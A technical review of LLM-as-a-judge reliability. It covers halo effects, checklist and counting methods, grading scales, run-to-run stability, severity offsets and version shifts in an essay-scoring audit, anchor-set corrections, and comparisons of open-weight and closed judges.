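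Psychologists call this leaking of an overall impression into separate scores the halo effect, and Edward Thorndike documented it in human raters in 1920. Vague criteria can have a similar effect. Song, Su and colleagues (2024) object in *FineSurE* that SummEval defines coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences", which would let a judge mark a summary down for bad grammar under coherence as well as fluency. Similar scores may also be correct, because a writer who is careful with facts is often careful with grammar too.

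*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, argues that they often conflate attributes such as fluency and relevance. One test is to damage a single attribute on purpose. An edit that damages only the grammar, for example, should not change the score for relevance. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at particular attributes, and found that the judges of the time did confuse criteria. True covariation can't explain such a result, because the edit changes only one attribute, but halo and vague criteria both can.

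### Removing overall quality from the scores

A team can also look for halo in existing scores if several raters have scored the same texts. The method, which comes from research on human examiners, estimates the score each text should get on each attribute, given the text's overall quality, the rater's severity and the attribute's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus this expected score. If a rater's residuals on different attributes still rise and fall together, something other than overall quality links them.

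Suppose two judges score four essays from 1 to 10 for grammar and for argument, and each essay's expected score is the same for both attributes.

| Essay | Expected score | Judge A: grammar, argument | Judge B: grammar, argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7, 7 | 7, 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

The raw scores for grammar and argument have a correlation of 1 for Judge A and 0.71 for Judge B. Even Judge B's correlation is high, because the better essays are better in both respects. Judge A scores both attributes a point too high for essays 1 and 3 and a point too low for essays 2 and 4, so its errors (the residuals) on the two attributes have a correlation of 1. Judge B's errors on grammar don't predict its errors on argument, and their correlation is 0.

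Residual correlation rules out the simplest kind of true covariation, where good essays are good on every attribute. It can't separate halo from vague criteria, since a judge that treats two criteria as the same will also make the same errors on both. Real links between particular attributes, such as vocabulary and style, remain in the residuals too. The method misses halo that all the raters share, because it counts a shared impression as overall quality.

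### Do judges show more halo than trained raters?

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured residual correlation in 12 judges as part of a wider audit of essay scoring, released in August. The judges graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its five official criteria. The expected scores came from a Rasch model, a standard tool in exam research:

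log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives level k, θ is the essay's quality, α is the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching level k from the level below. ρ allows for differences between repeated runs. The halo figure is the average correlation between a rater's residuals on different criteria.

The judges averaged 0.26. Sunkavalli calculated the same measure for trained human raters of ASAP, an older collection of English school essays. It was close to 0 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another, averaging 0.15. This suggested that judges show at least as much halo as trained people, but the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages and with different rubrics. So 11 of the judges scored the ASAP essays on the traits that the human raters had used, and Sunkavalli fitted one model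 per set to the scores from judges and people together.

| Comparison | Judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and rubrics | 0.15 to 0.49 (mean 0.26) | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Same essays and traits, ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and traits, ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This reversed the result. On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. But the human figures also rose, even though the human raters and their essays were the same. They were at most 0.26 when the model included only people, and at least 0.36 when it included the judges.

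One possible reason is that the estimate of an essay's overall quality draws on 11 judges and only two people. A person who rates an essay higher than the judges do will then have positive residuals on every trait, which looks like halo even if it is only a difference of opinion. The ENEM data fit this explanation, since the human reference scores were outnumbered by 12 judges and had a residual correlation of 0.48. Sunkavalli ran the same-essay comparison only after seeing the earlier result, and considers the question unresolved.

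### One call per attribute

Scoring each criterion in a separate call may reduce halo. Sunkavalli tested this on 125 essays with six cheaper judges that had originally scored all five criteria in a single response. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. This was a small follow-up outside the study's registered plan, but the effect is large.

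Reducing the halo effect doesn't necessarily improve agreement with people. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024, scored school essays on five criteria, either all in one call or with a separate call for each criterion. On one essay task, separate calls raised the rank correlation with human scores in eight of ten comparisons, but by at most 0.05, and GPT-4o's correlation on writing conventions fell from 0.39 to 0.36. Adding background information and three example essays to the separate calls raised GPT-4o's correlations by a further 0.05 to 0.11 but left Llama's unchanged or slightly lower.

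Other results are also mixed. Rao and Callison-Burch had their LLM judges score attributes both together and separately, and reached the same main conclusions either way. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of student answers in economics and medicine, recommends working through the criteria one by one in medicine. For economics, it instead recommends larger models and prompts that include training material.

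Halo can fall a lot while agreement with human scores changes little, because human sub-scores are themselves strongly correlated (0.54 to 0.74 for the ASAP raters). A judge that copied one overall mark into every box would still agree fairly well with people on each attribute, so agreement on each attribute can't be used to detect halo. A team that wants to know whether an answer is more complete than it is clear should compare the gap between the judge's two scores with the gap between the human ones.

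### Turning an attribute into a checklist

Separate calls can't repair a vague criterion. Checklist methods replace the criterion with narrower questions. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does this in three steps:

1. People divide the attribute into parts. For fluency, these include formatting, grammar and readability.
2. They write yes-or-no questions for each part, such as whether every word is spelled correctly. GPT-4o adds variations and more specific questions, then removes any that overlap or belong to another attribute.
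3. The judge answers the questions, and the score is the share of yes answers. Fifteen out of 20 gives 0.75.

People choose the parts because language models tended to mix up attributes such as coherence and fluency when they chose the parts alone. The judge answers several questions per prompt because asking them one at a time made no noticeable difference in a pilot.

Lee and colleagues tested 12 judges from 2024 on SummEval's summaries and on chatbot conversations, and compared the checklist with G-EVAL's prompt for a single rating. The table shows some of the results on summaries.

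| Measure | Single rating | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among all 12 judges (alpha) | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among three large open-weight judges (alpha) | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Agreement among three small judges (alpha) | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o's correlation with people | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-Large's correlation with people | 0.52 | 0.55 |
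| Llama-3.1-8B's correlation with people | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Judges agreed much more when they used the checklist, but the size of the gain depends on the statistic. For the large judges on conversations, alpha rose from 0.01 to 0.67, but kappa only from 0.51 to 0.67. Judges may also match more easily on a yes-or-no answer than on a five-point rating, although Lee and colleagues report that the format alone doesn't explain the improvement.

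Replacing a single rating with about 25 questions per attribute raised correlation with human ratings for all 12 judges on summaries and for 10 of 12 on conversations. The judges that did worst with a single rating gained the most, and the best ones hardly gained. Some of the improvement may come from fewer ties, since 25 questions allow 26 different scores. The single ratings in this comparison didn't use probability weighting, which would also have broken ties.

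A checklist for one attribute can still include questions that measure another. In one published example, the judge assessed how natural a chatbot's reply sounded, and its only "no" was to a question about whether each sentence related to the topic, which is closer to relevance. Every answer also counts equally, so a spelling mistake can lower the score as much as an unclear message.

Narrower questions don't remove all disagreement either. When three people answered the relevance questions for 100 summaries, their kappa was 0.53. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels increased agreement among judges but not their agreement with humans. On all seven datasets with graded criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch used, the judges already agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

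### Counting sentences and facts

FineSurE, the summary evaluator from Song and colleagues, replaces ratings with counts. The judge marks each sentence as sound or assigns it a type of error. It then matches the sentences to a list of key facts from the source, preferably written by people. Three scores follow:

faithfulness = sentences without an error / all sentences

completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts

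conciseness = sentences that contain a key fact / all sentences

In their example, one of a summary's three sentences is free of errors, so the summary is 33% faithful. Two of the three sentences contain key facts, so it is 67% concise. Those two sentences cover three of the four key facts, so it is 75% complete.

These definitions leave the judge much less room to score by overall impression than a coherence rating does. The scores still aren't fully independent, because completeness and conciseness use the same matching of facts to sentences, so one missed match can lower both. Conciseness is also a coarse measure, since a long sentence with one key fact and a lot of padding gets full credit.

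With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, FineSurE classified sentences as faithful or not with a balanced accuracy of 86.4%. Its faithfulness scores for whole summaries had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores, compared with 0.83 for G-EVAL, so counting sentences brought no clear gain. Unlike G-EVAL, FineSurE also shows which sentences contain errors. The judge was worse at naming the type of error, with an average accuracy of 42% across seven types, where guessing would give 14%.

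### Which grading scale?

A team that keeps a graded rating has to choose a scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 (*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, January 2026). The table shows the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one group scores consistently lower than the other.

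| Benchmark | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

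The 0-to-5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but what the raters were judging mattered far more than the scale. With 25 items per benchmark, the smaller differences between scales could easily be noise. Raters could also give fractional scores, such as 3.7, even on the shortest scale, so the study compares the scales' ranges rather than how many levels they have. It doesn't include a yes-or-no scale.

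Agreement was weak on summaries and chatbot answers, despite the high figures for all the items together. On SummEval's items, the reliability of the panel average was 0.93 for the 12 people and 0.57 for the six models. Adjusted for panel size, reliability was about 0.53 for a single person and 0.18 for a single model, so the models disagreed with one another more than the people did on these items.

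There is less evidence on the number of levels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that judges were slightly more reliable with five points than with three on a set of chatbot conversations, and that seven points brought no consistent further gain. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models and found that changing the scale alone could shift the measured bias of sentiment and toxicity ratings by up to 0.93 points. Scores from different scales may therefore not be comparable, even when the judge is the same.

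Using fewer levels also automatically makes agreement look better. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research reports, had LLM judges and people decide whether reports met each criterion. Dropping the "partly met" option raised their agreement, measured by macro-F1, from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76. Random labels would score about 0.33 with three equally common options and 0.50 with two, so much of the rise could come from having one option fewer.

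### Concrete and abstract attributes

The same arithmetic complicates comparisons between attributes. In the benchmark *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), GPT-5.4-mini judged formulas that AI agents had proposed. It checked validity with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a formula ever gave impossible negative values, and scored structure on five levels, according to how much of a hidden law the formula had recovered. It matched the majority of five experts exactly on 92% of the validity checks and 66.7% of the structure scores.

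The gap between validity and structure largely reflects the number of levels in each scale rather than the difficulty of judging structure. The judge was within one level of the experts on 98.5% of the structure scores. Its kappa was 0.82 for validity, and its weighted kappa was 0.84 for structure. The experts agreed with one another about as well, at 0.87 and 0.84.

Exact agreement can also mislead when some labels are much more common than others. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, a rule that gave the same scores to every reply matched 60% of the human labels. The three conventional judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested matched 39% to 55%.

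Attributes are easier to compare when the answer format is the same for all of them. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had experts and LLM judges compare research plans on several criteria. They agreed in 78% to 84% of cases on whether a plan addressed the requirements, but in only 50% to 66% on whether its execution was clear. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), which tested whether judges follow a rubric's definition of its scale, found a similar pattern. On SummEval, six of seven judges did best on consistency with the article and worst on coherence or relevance. The seventh, GPT-5.4, did worst on consistency.

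Abstract attributes aren't always a problem for LLM judges. In the study of economics and medicine answers, replacing one human rater with the best LLM didn't lower the group's agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* also reports no drop in agreement for the graded criteria. Its criteria covered structure and subject knowledge as well as formal features.

Low agreement between judges and people can also come from unreliable human ratings. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (June 2026), Contreras had people and a panel of three LLM judges rate how 25 models behaved in open-ended replies. Across models, the correlation between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness. But the reliability of the human ratings was only 0.31 for deference and 0.62 for guardedness, so by the ceiling formula,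 no judge could be expected to exceed a correlation of about 0.56 on deference or 0.79 on guardedness. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only 25 models. Their approximate 95% intervals are −0.16 to 0.59 for deference and 0.31 to 0.82 for guardedness.

In Contreras's data, the LLM judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the length of the reply, while the human ratings correlated at only 0.44. People may have allowed for how much detail the question called for. If so, the judges' ratings reflected length more than verbosity.

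## Do a judge's scores stay stable and on the same scale?

A judge that measures the right attribute can still score it too high or too low. This can happen even if the judge is repeatable, meaning that it gives the same answer the same score twice, because it can be equally severe or lenient each time. A judge that scores at the right level may also stop doing so when its provider updates the model.

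### Scoring the same answer twice

Much of the variation between repeated scores comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0, the model picks the most likely token. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of flips between repeated verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

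Some newer judges also vary at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had judges compare the same answers ten times with the temperature at 0 and the model version fixed. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions, two runs of the same judge disagreed on average on 0.24% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari didn't isolate the cause but suspects, among other things, that providers' servers process requests in changing batches, which slightly alters rounding and can tip a close verdict. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three runs at temperature 0 agreed almost perfectly for Claude Opus 4.6 (alpha 0.998) but less well for GPT-5.4 Pro (0.877).

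A judge's individual verdicts can change from one run to the next, but its average over hundreds of answers is much steadier, and a team can rely on it. For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, an open-weight judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times at temperature 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time, and no model's average varied by more than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning the judge of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, moved the total score by about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts.

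Small differences between average scores still need careful interpretation. The judge for *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about the same size as the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

### Repeatable but wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured how repeatable judges' scores were and how well they agreed with people's scores on the same answers. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produced 300 answers to 100 questions, and nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100. Two small open-weight judges from 2024 then scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

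| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average difference from the human score | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Correlation on factual questions | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Correlation on mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Correlation on reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Noise in the human ratings can't explain the weak correlations, because the nine people's ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97, which is unusually high. Llama-3-8B's scores were more repeatable than the other judge's, but also more lenient and less accurate.

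Current judges are stronger than these two, and current chatbots write far better answers than GPT-2, so the correlations themselves are of little use today. But Norman and colleagues found the same combination in a newer model, Qwen 3 8B, from 2025. Its repeatability on MT-Bench was 0.992, the highest in their study. It also favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts, although each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often. Its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29.

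### An audit of severity

Sunkavalli's essay audit, the source of the halo figures above, is the most detailed study of severity in LLM judges so far. It covers 2,377 student essays, 977 from ENEM and 1,400 from ASAP. Twelve judges from four developers each scored the ENEM essays three times at temperature 0.7, and 11 of them did the same for ASAP. All the judges ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, which left less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

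ENEM totals run from 0 to 1,000. On the same essays, Llama 3.3 70B gave scores that averaged 30 points above the human reference, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores that averaged 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team choosing a judge by correlation would have seen little difference between them.

An invented example shows why. Judge B gives every essay 200 points less than Judge A.

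| Essay | Human | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 520 | 320 |
| 2 | 560 | 480 | 280 |
| 3 | 640 | 720 | 520 |
| 4 | 800 | 680 | 480 |
| Average | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Correlation with the human scores | | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Essays that pass at 600 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The formula for correlation first subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores, which removes the 200 points and leaves identical values for the two judges. The pass mark of 600 applies to the scores themselves, so Judge B fails everyone. In the audit, Amazon's Nova Lite was 148 points too severe. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed according to the human reference but failed according to Nova Lite.

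Trained people differ much less in severity than LLM judges. On each of the four ASAP essay sets, the two human raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while those of the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15% to 33%. A wider gap is expected between the extremes of 11 judges than between two people, but Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which allow for group size, and the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

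The human reference for ENEM is weaker because it has only one set of scores per essay, taken from essay-correction websites, with no information about the raters. A judge's distance from the human level is therefore uncertain, but the 219-point gap between the judges doesn't depend on the reference.

Two registered predictions about scoring failed. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on weighted kappa, and chance alone could have produced one of 0.107. Smaller real effects remain possible because the test could not have detected them. The judges were also less accurate than Sunkavalli predicted. Even the best judge was further from the human scores than a second trained rater on three of the four ASAP sets.

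### Why averaging repeated scores doesn't remove bias

Averaging several runs makes a score more repeatable, and it is tempting to assume that it also makes the score more accurate. If a judge scores each essay k times, the error of its average score has three parts:

mean squared error = offset² + disagreement about particular essays + repeat variance / k

The offset is the judge's average distance from the human scores. Increasing the number of runs, k, reduces only the repeat variance. With three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 243 points. At the average judge's repeat variance of about 1,900, unlimited runs would lower that error only to about 242. Removing the 189-point offset instead would lower it to about 153.

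Lowering the temperature has the same limitation, since it makes a severe judge more consistent but still severe. Depending on the judge, 38% to 100% of the repeat variance came from running at 0.7 instead of 0, but no judge's average score differed by more than 9 points between the two settings.

### When the provider changes the model

The audit's 12 judges included five pairs of an older and a newer model. In all five pairs, switching from the older model to the newer one shifted the scores by more than chance could explain.

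| Change | Shift in average ENEM score | Weighted kappa with the human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, its scores would have fallen by 133 points even if both groups wrote equally well. The direction of the change was unpredictable, since Claude Sonnet scored more leniently after one update and more severely after the next.

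Sunkavalli had predicted that in such shifts, severity would change while weighted kappa stayed the same. This was another null result, because kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases. Kappa still doesn't reliably reveal these shifts. It tends to rise when a judge moves closer to the human level and fall when it moves away, but Llama went from 30 points above that level to 40 below, and its kappa stayed at 0.38.

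With hosted models, some of a shift could come from changes in how the platform runs them. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by using fixed, downloaded weights. They had three pairs of open-weight models score research proposals based on machine learning papers, and each pair changed in a different way:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation.
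- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so adding a constant to its scores can't restore the old scale.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed from one proposal to the next. Its predecessor had spread its scores more widely.

Mistral's problem depended on the task and the prompt's wording. Rewording the prompt restored part of the variation, and the model could still tell good code reviews from bad ones. Zhang and Yang also compared two closed judges and found GPT-5.5 stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations. Newer judges are therefore not always harsher, nor are they always better at telling good work from bad.

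A provider can also withdraw a judge. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English parts of the audit, so only 11 judges scored the ASAP essays. According to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4* page, the model reached its end of life on Bedrock on 14 October 2026, and requests to it now fail. Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison when an older Gemini Pro model became unavailable during the study. AWS promises at least 12 months between a model's launch on Bedrock and its end of life, according to its *Model lifecycle* page, and Anthropic says on its *Model deprecations* page that it regularly retires older models. A team that tracks scores for several years should expect to change judges unless it runs a downloaded model.

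### From student essays to model outputs

The audit's severity estimates apply only to the material and rubric that produced them, so the exact figures don't transfer to chatbot answers or even to other essays. Some judges' severity changed by as much as 0.84 human standard deviations between ENEM and ASAP. Grading the same ENEM essays with a single overall score instead of five criteria changed severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations. Rewording the rubric left the order of the judges almost unchanged in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed it considerably in English (0.56).

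Studies of model outputs also find that judges differ from each other and that scores shift between versions of the same judge. Ayyagari had four judges score the same MT-Bench answers from ten models on a scale of 1 to 10. The judges' average scores ranged from 7.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 9.58 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.33, so scores fell with the update to 4.6, as they did on the essays.

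*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied chatbot replies and summaries that people had rated on a total of nine attributes. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised the average score on eight of the nine, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. Keeping the judge but telling it to be stricter had a larger effect, lowering the average score on eight of the nine by 0.04 to 0.23.

### Anchor sets

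The usual remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have scored. Sunkavalli tested this remedy after the registered analyses, so the results are exploratory. The simplest correction takes a judge's average offset from the human scores on the anchors and subtracts it from all later scores. The table shows the typical error on essays outside the anchor set, averaged over the judges.

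| Correction | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average offset from 10 essays | 167 |
| Average offset from 30 essays | 162 |
| Average offset from 100 essays | 160 |
| Straight line fitted to 100 essays | 154 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few anchor essays. The remaining error is largely disagreement about particular essays, which an offset can't remove. With 100 anchor essays, the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of its pass/fail decisions were still wrong.

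Subtracting a constant offset also works only if the judge is equally severe on good and bad work. On two of the four ASAP sets, the judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, and on another set they did the reverse. In either case, subtracting the average offset leaves errors at both ends of the scale.

Detecting a version change is easier than correcting for it and doesn't require human scores. The team has the old and new versions score the same items and tests whether the average difference is zero. For four of the audit's five shifts, 20 essays gave this test at least an 86% chance of detection. The fifth, a 19-point shift in Claude Opus, needed about 100 essays. The difference between two versions varied from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair. Dividing by the square root of the number of essays gives a standard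 error of 11 to 23 points for 20 essays, which makes a 19-point shift hard to tell from noise, and 5 to 10 points for 100. Saving the old version's scores in advance keeps the test possible, since the old version may no longer be available later.

During continuous monitoring, a fall in a chatbot's average score can mean either that the chatbot has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. Li's solution is to have the current judge keep re-scoring human-rated anchors alongside the chatbot's new replies. The chatbot can't affect the anchors, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed.

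Li simulated streams of 1,200 replies in which the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash after the first 300. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 replies, Li's method detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one re-scored every five replies, it detected the change in every run on chatbot replies and in 83% of runs on summaries, typically after about 500 more replies. In chatbot streams where nothing had changed, running an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of streams, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Li's method, which allows for repeated checking, raised one in 3%.

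A monitor that tracks only the average could miss a failure like Mistral's. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a new version goes into use. They advise against using the new version if more than half of its scores are identical or it barely separates sound items from flawed ones. If the order of the items changes more than it does between two runs of the same version, they advise re-scoring the old items or keeping the old judge. If the scores have only shifted up or down, a correction based on the anchors may be enough. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but applied them unchanged to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The check indicated that a correction was needed, and the correction reduced the share of proposals scored on opposite sides of the cut-off from 33% to 19%.

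## Do closed models judge better than open ones, and what does each choice cost?

In recent comparisons, the best open-weight judges match closed ones when they have a reference answer and trail them by a few points on a harder task without one. Small general-purpose models do much worse, although further training can make one useful for a single task. A team that uses an open-weight judge can also keep the same version for years, so it never has to correct its scores after a provider's update.

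### Judging with a reference answer

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 closed and 43 open-weight judges on 1,994 answers. The questions came from six collections covering encyclopedia articles, technical support, conversations and company documents. Three trained annotators scored every answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Each judge scored every answer twice, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped the second time, and the study averaged the two scores.

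A judge then had to pass two tests:

1. Its scores must have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score.
2. Its average kappa with the three annotators must not fall too far below the annotators' kappa with one another. The measure is

z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between humans. A judge passes if z is above −1. Han and colleagues call it "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is higher.

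Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the correlation test and 27 passed both tests. Five of those 27 were closed models, namely GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The other 22 were open-weight models: five Llama models from Meta, four Nemotron models from NVIDIA, three models from Mistral, three Qwen models from Alibaba, the two gpt-oss models from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B from Google, Phi-3.5-MoE from Microsoft and three community models.

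By these counts, 45% of the closed judges and 51% of the open-weight ones passed. But a recount from the published z-scores shows that which group has the higher pass rate depends on the cut-off.

| Requirement | Closed judges (of 11) | Open-weight judges (of 43) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of at least 0.80 | 10 | 26 |
| The same, and z above −1 | 5 | 22 |
| The same, and z above −1.96 | 9 | 24 |

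GPT-4, GPT-4o, the chat version of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite fall between the two cut-offs. With the looser cut-off, 82% of the closed judges and 56% of the open-weight judges pass. Most of the closed judges that failed ranked the answers much as people did but gave them different scores, which may be another case of severity.

Model size explains the results better than whether a model is open or closed. None of the 14 open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters passed, while 22 of the other 29 models did. The smallest model to pass was Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters.

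Only four judges were "super-consistent", and all four were open-weight. Han and colleagues consider whether such judges are more reliable than individual people or merely miss nuances. The highest kappa was 0.813, and the annotators averaged 0.801 with one another, so the difference is too small to need either explanation.

The z-scores are hard to interpret. If μ and σ came only from the three pairs of humans, as in the published formula, a higher kappa would always mean a higher z. But Llama-3.1-8B has a slightly higher kappa than GPT-4o (0.730 versus 0.728) and a much lower z (−2.73 versus −1.55). The paper also describes the human baseline as changing with the judge in the group, so the pass mark evidently differs between judges. The kappas are safer to compare, and by that measure the best open-weight judge is level with GPT-4.5 (0.813 versus 0.806).

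Four Llama and Mixtral models wrote the answers and also served as judges. One of these, Mixtral-8x22B, came first. A preference for its own answers could have helped it, but Gemma 3 27B, which wrote none of the answers, did about as well.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result without human labels. Five candidate judges scored the same 2,000 answers from 0 to 4 against a source text. The scores of the open-weight Qwen3-32B had a rank correlation of 0.878 with those of GPT-4.1-mini, a small closed model, and 0.881 with those of the larger open-weight Llama-3.3-70B. Zhao and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B because they could run it locally at lower cost.

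This shows that one judge could replace the other for ranking answers, but not that either judged correctly or that the two were equally strict. The newer Qwen3.8-27B agreed less with these three judges, so a team can't assume that the latest open-weight model is the best substitute.

### Judging without a reference answer

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a harder comparison in *OSReward*. They tested judges on recordings of computer-using agents, programs that click and type to carry out tasks in ordinary software. The judge read the instruction, the agent's written reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots, then decided without a reference answer whether the agent had completed the task.

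The benchmark has 1,019 recordings, of which people judged 440 successful. Three annotators labelled each recording independently, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. A subset of 284 hard cases consists mostly of recordings the annotators disagreed on. About 70% of the subset are failures, so a judge that always answered "failed" would be right about 70% of the time. Balanced accuracy is therefore the better measure for this subset.

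| Judge | Access | Accuracy, all cases | Successes accepted, hard cases | Failures caught, hard cases | Balanced accuracy, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 89.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 89.5% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 87.0% | 86.0% | 44.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 86.1% | 79.1% | 46.5% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 85.9% | 83.7% | 42.1% | 62.9% |
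| Qwen3.5-397B | Open-weight | 85.8% | 91.9% | 43.9% | 67.9% |

Across all cases, the two best open-weight judges trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by about four points. On the hard cases, Qwen3.5-397B was 1.8 points behind Opus in balanced accuracy and slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. There were so few hard cases, however, that these figures have a sampling error of about 3 points.

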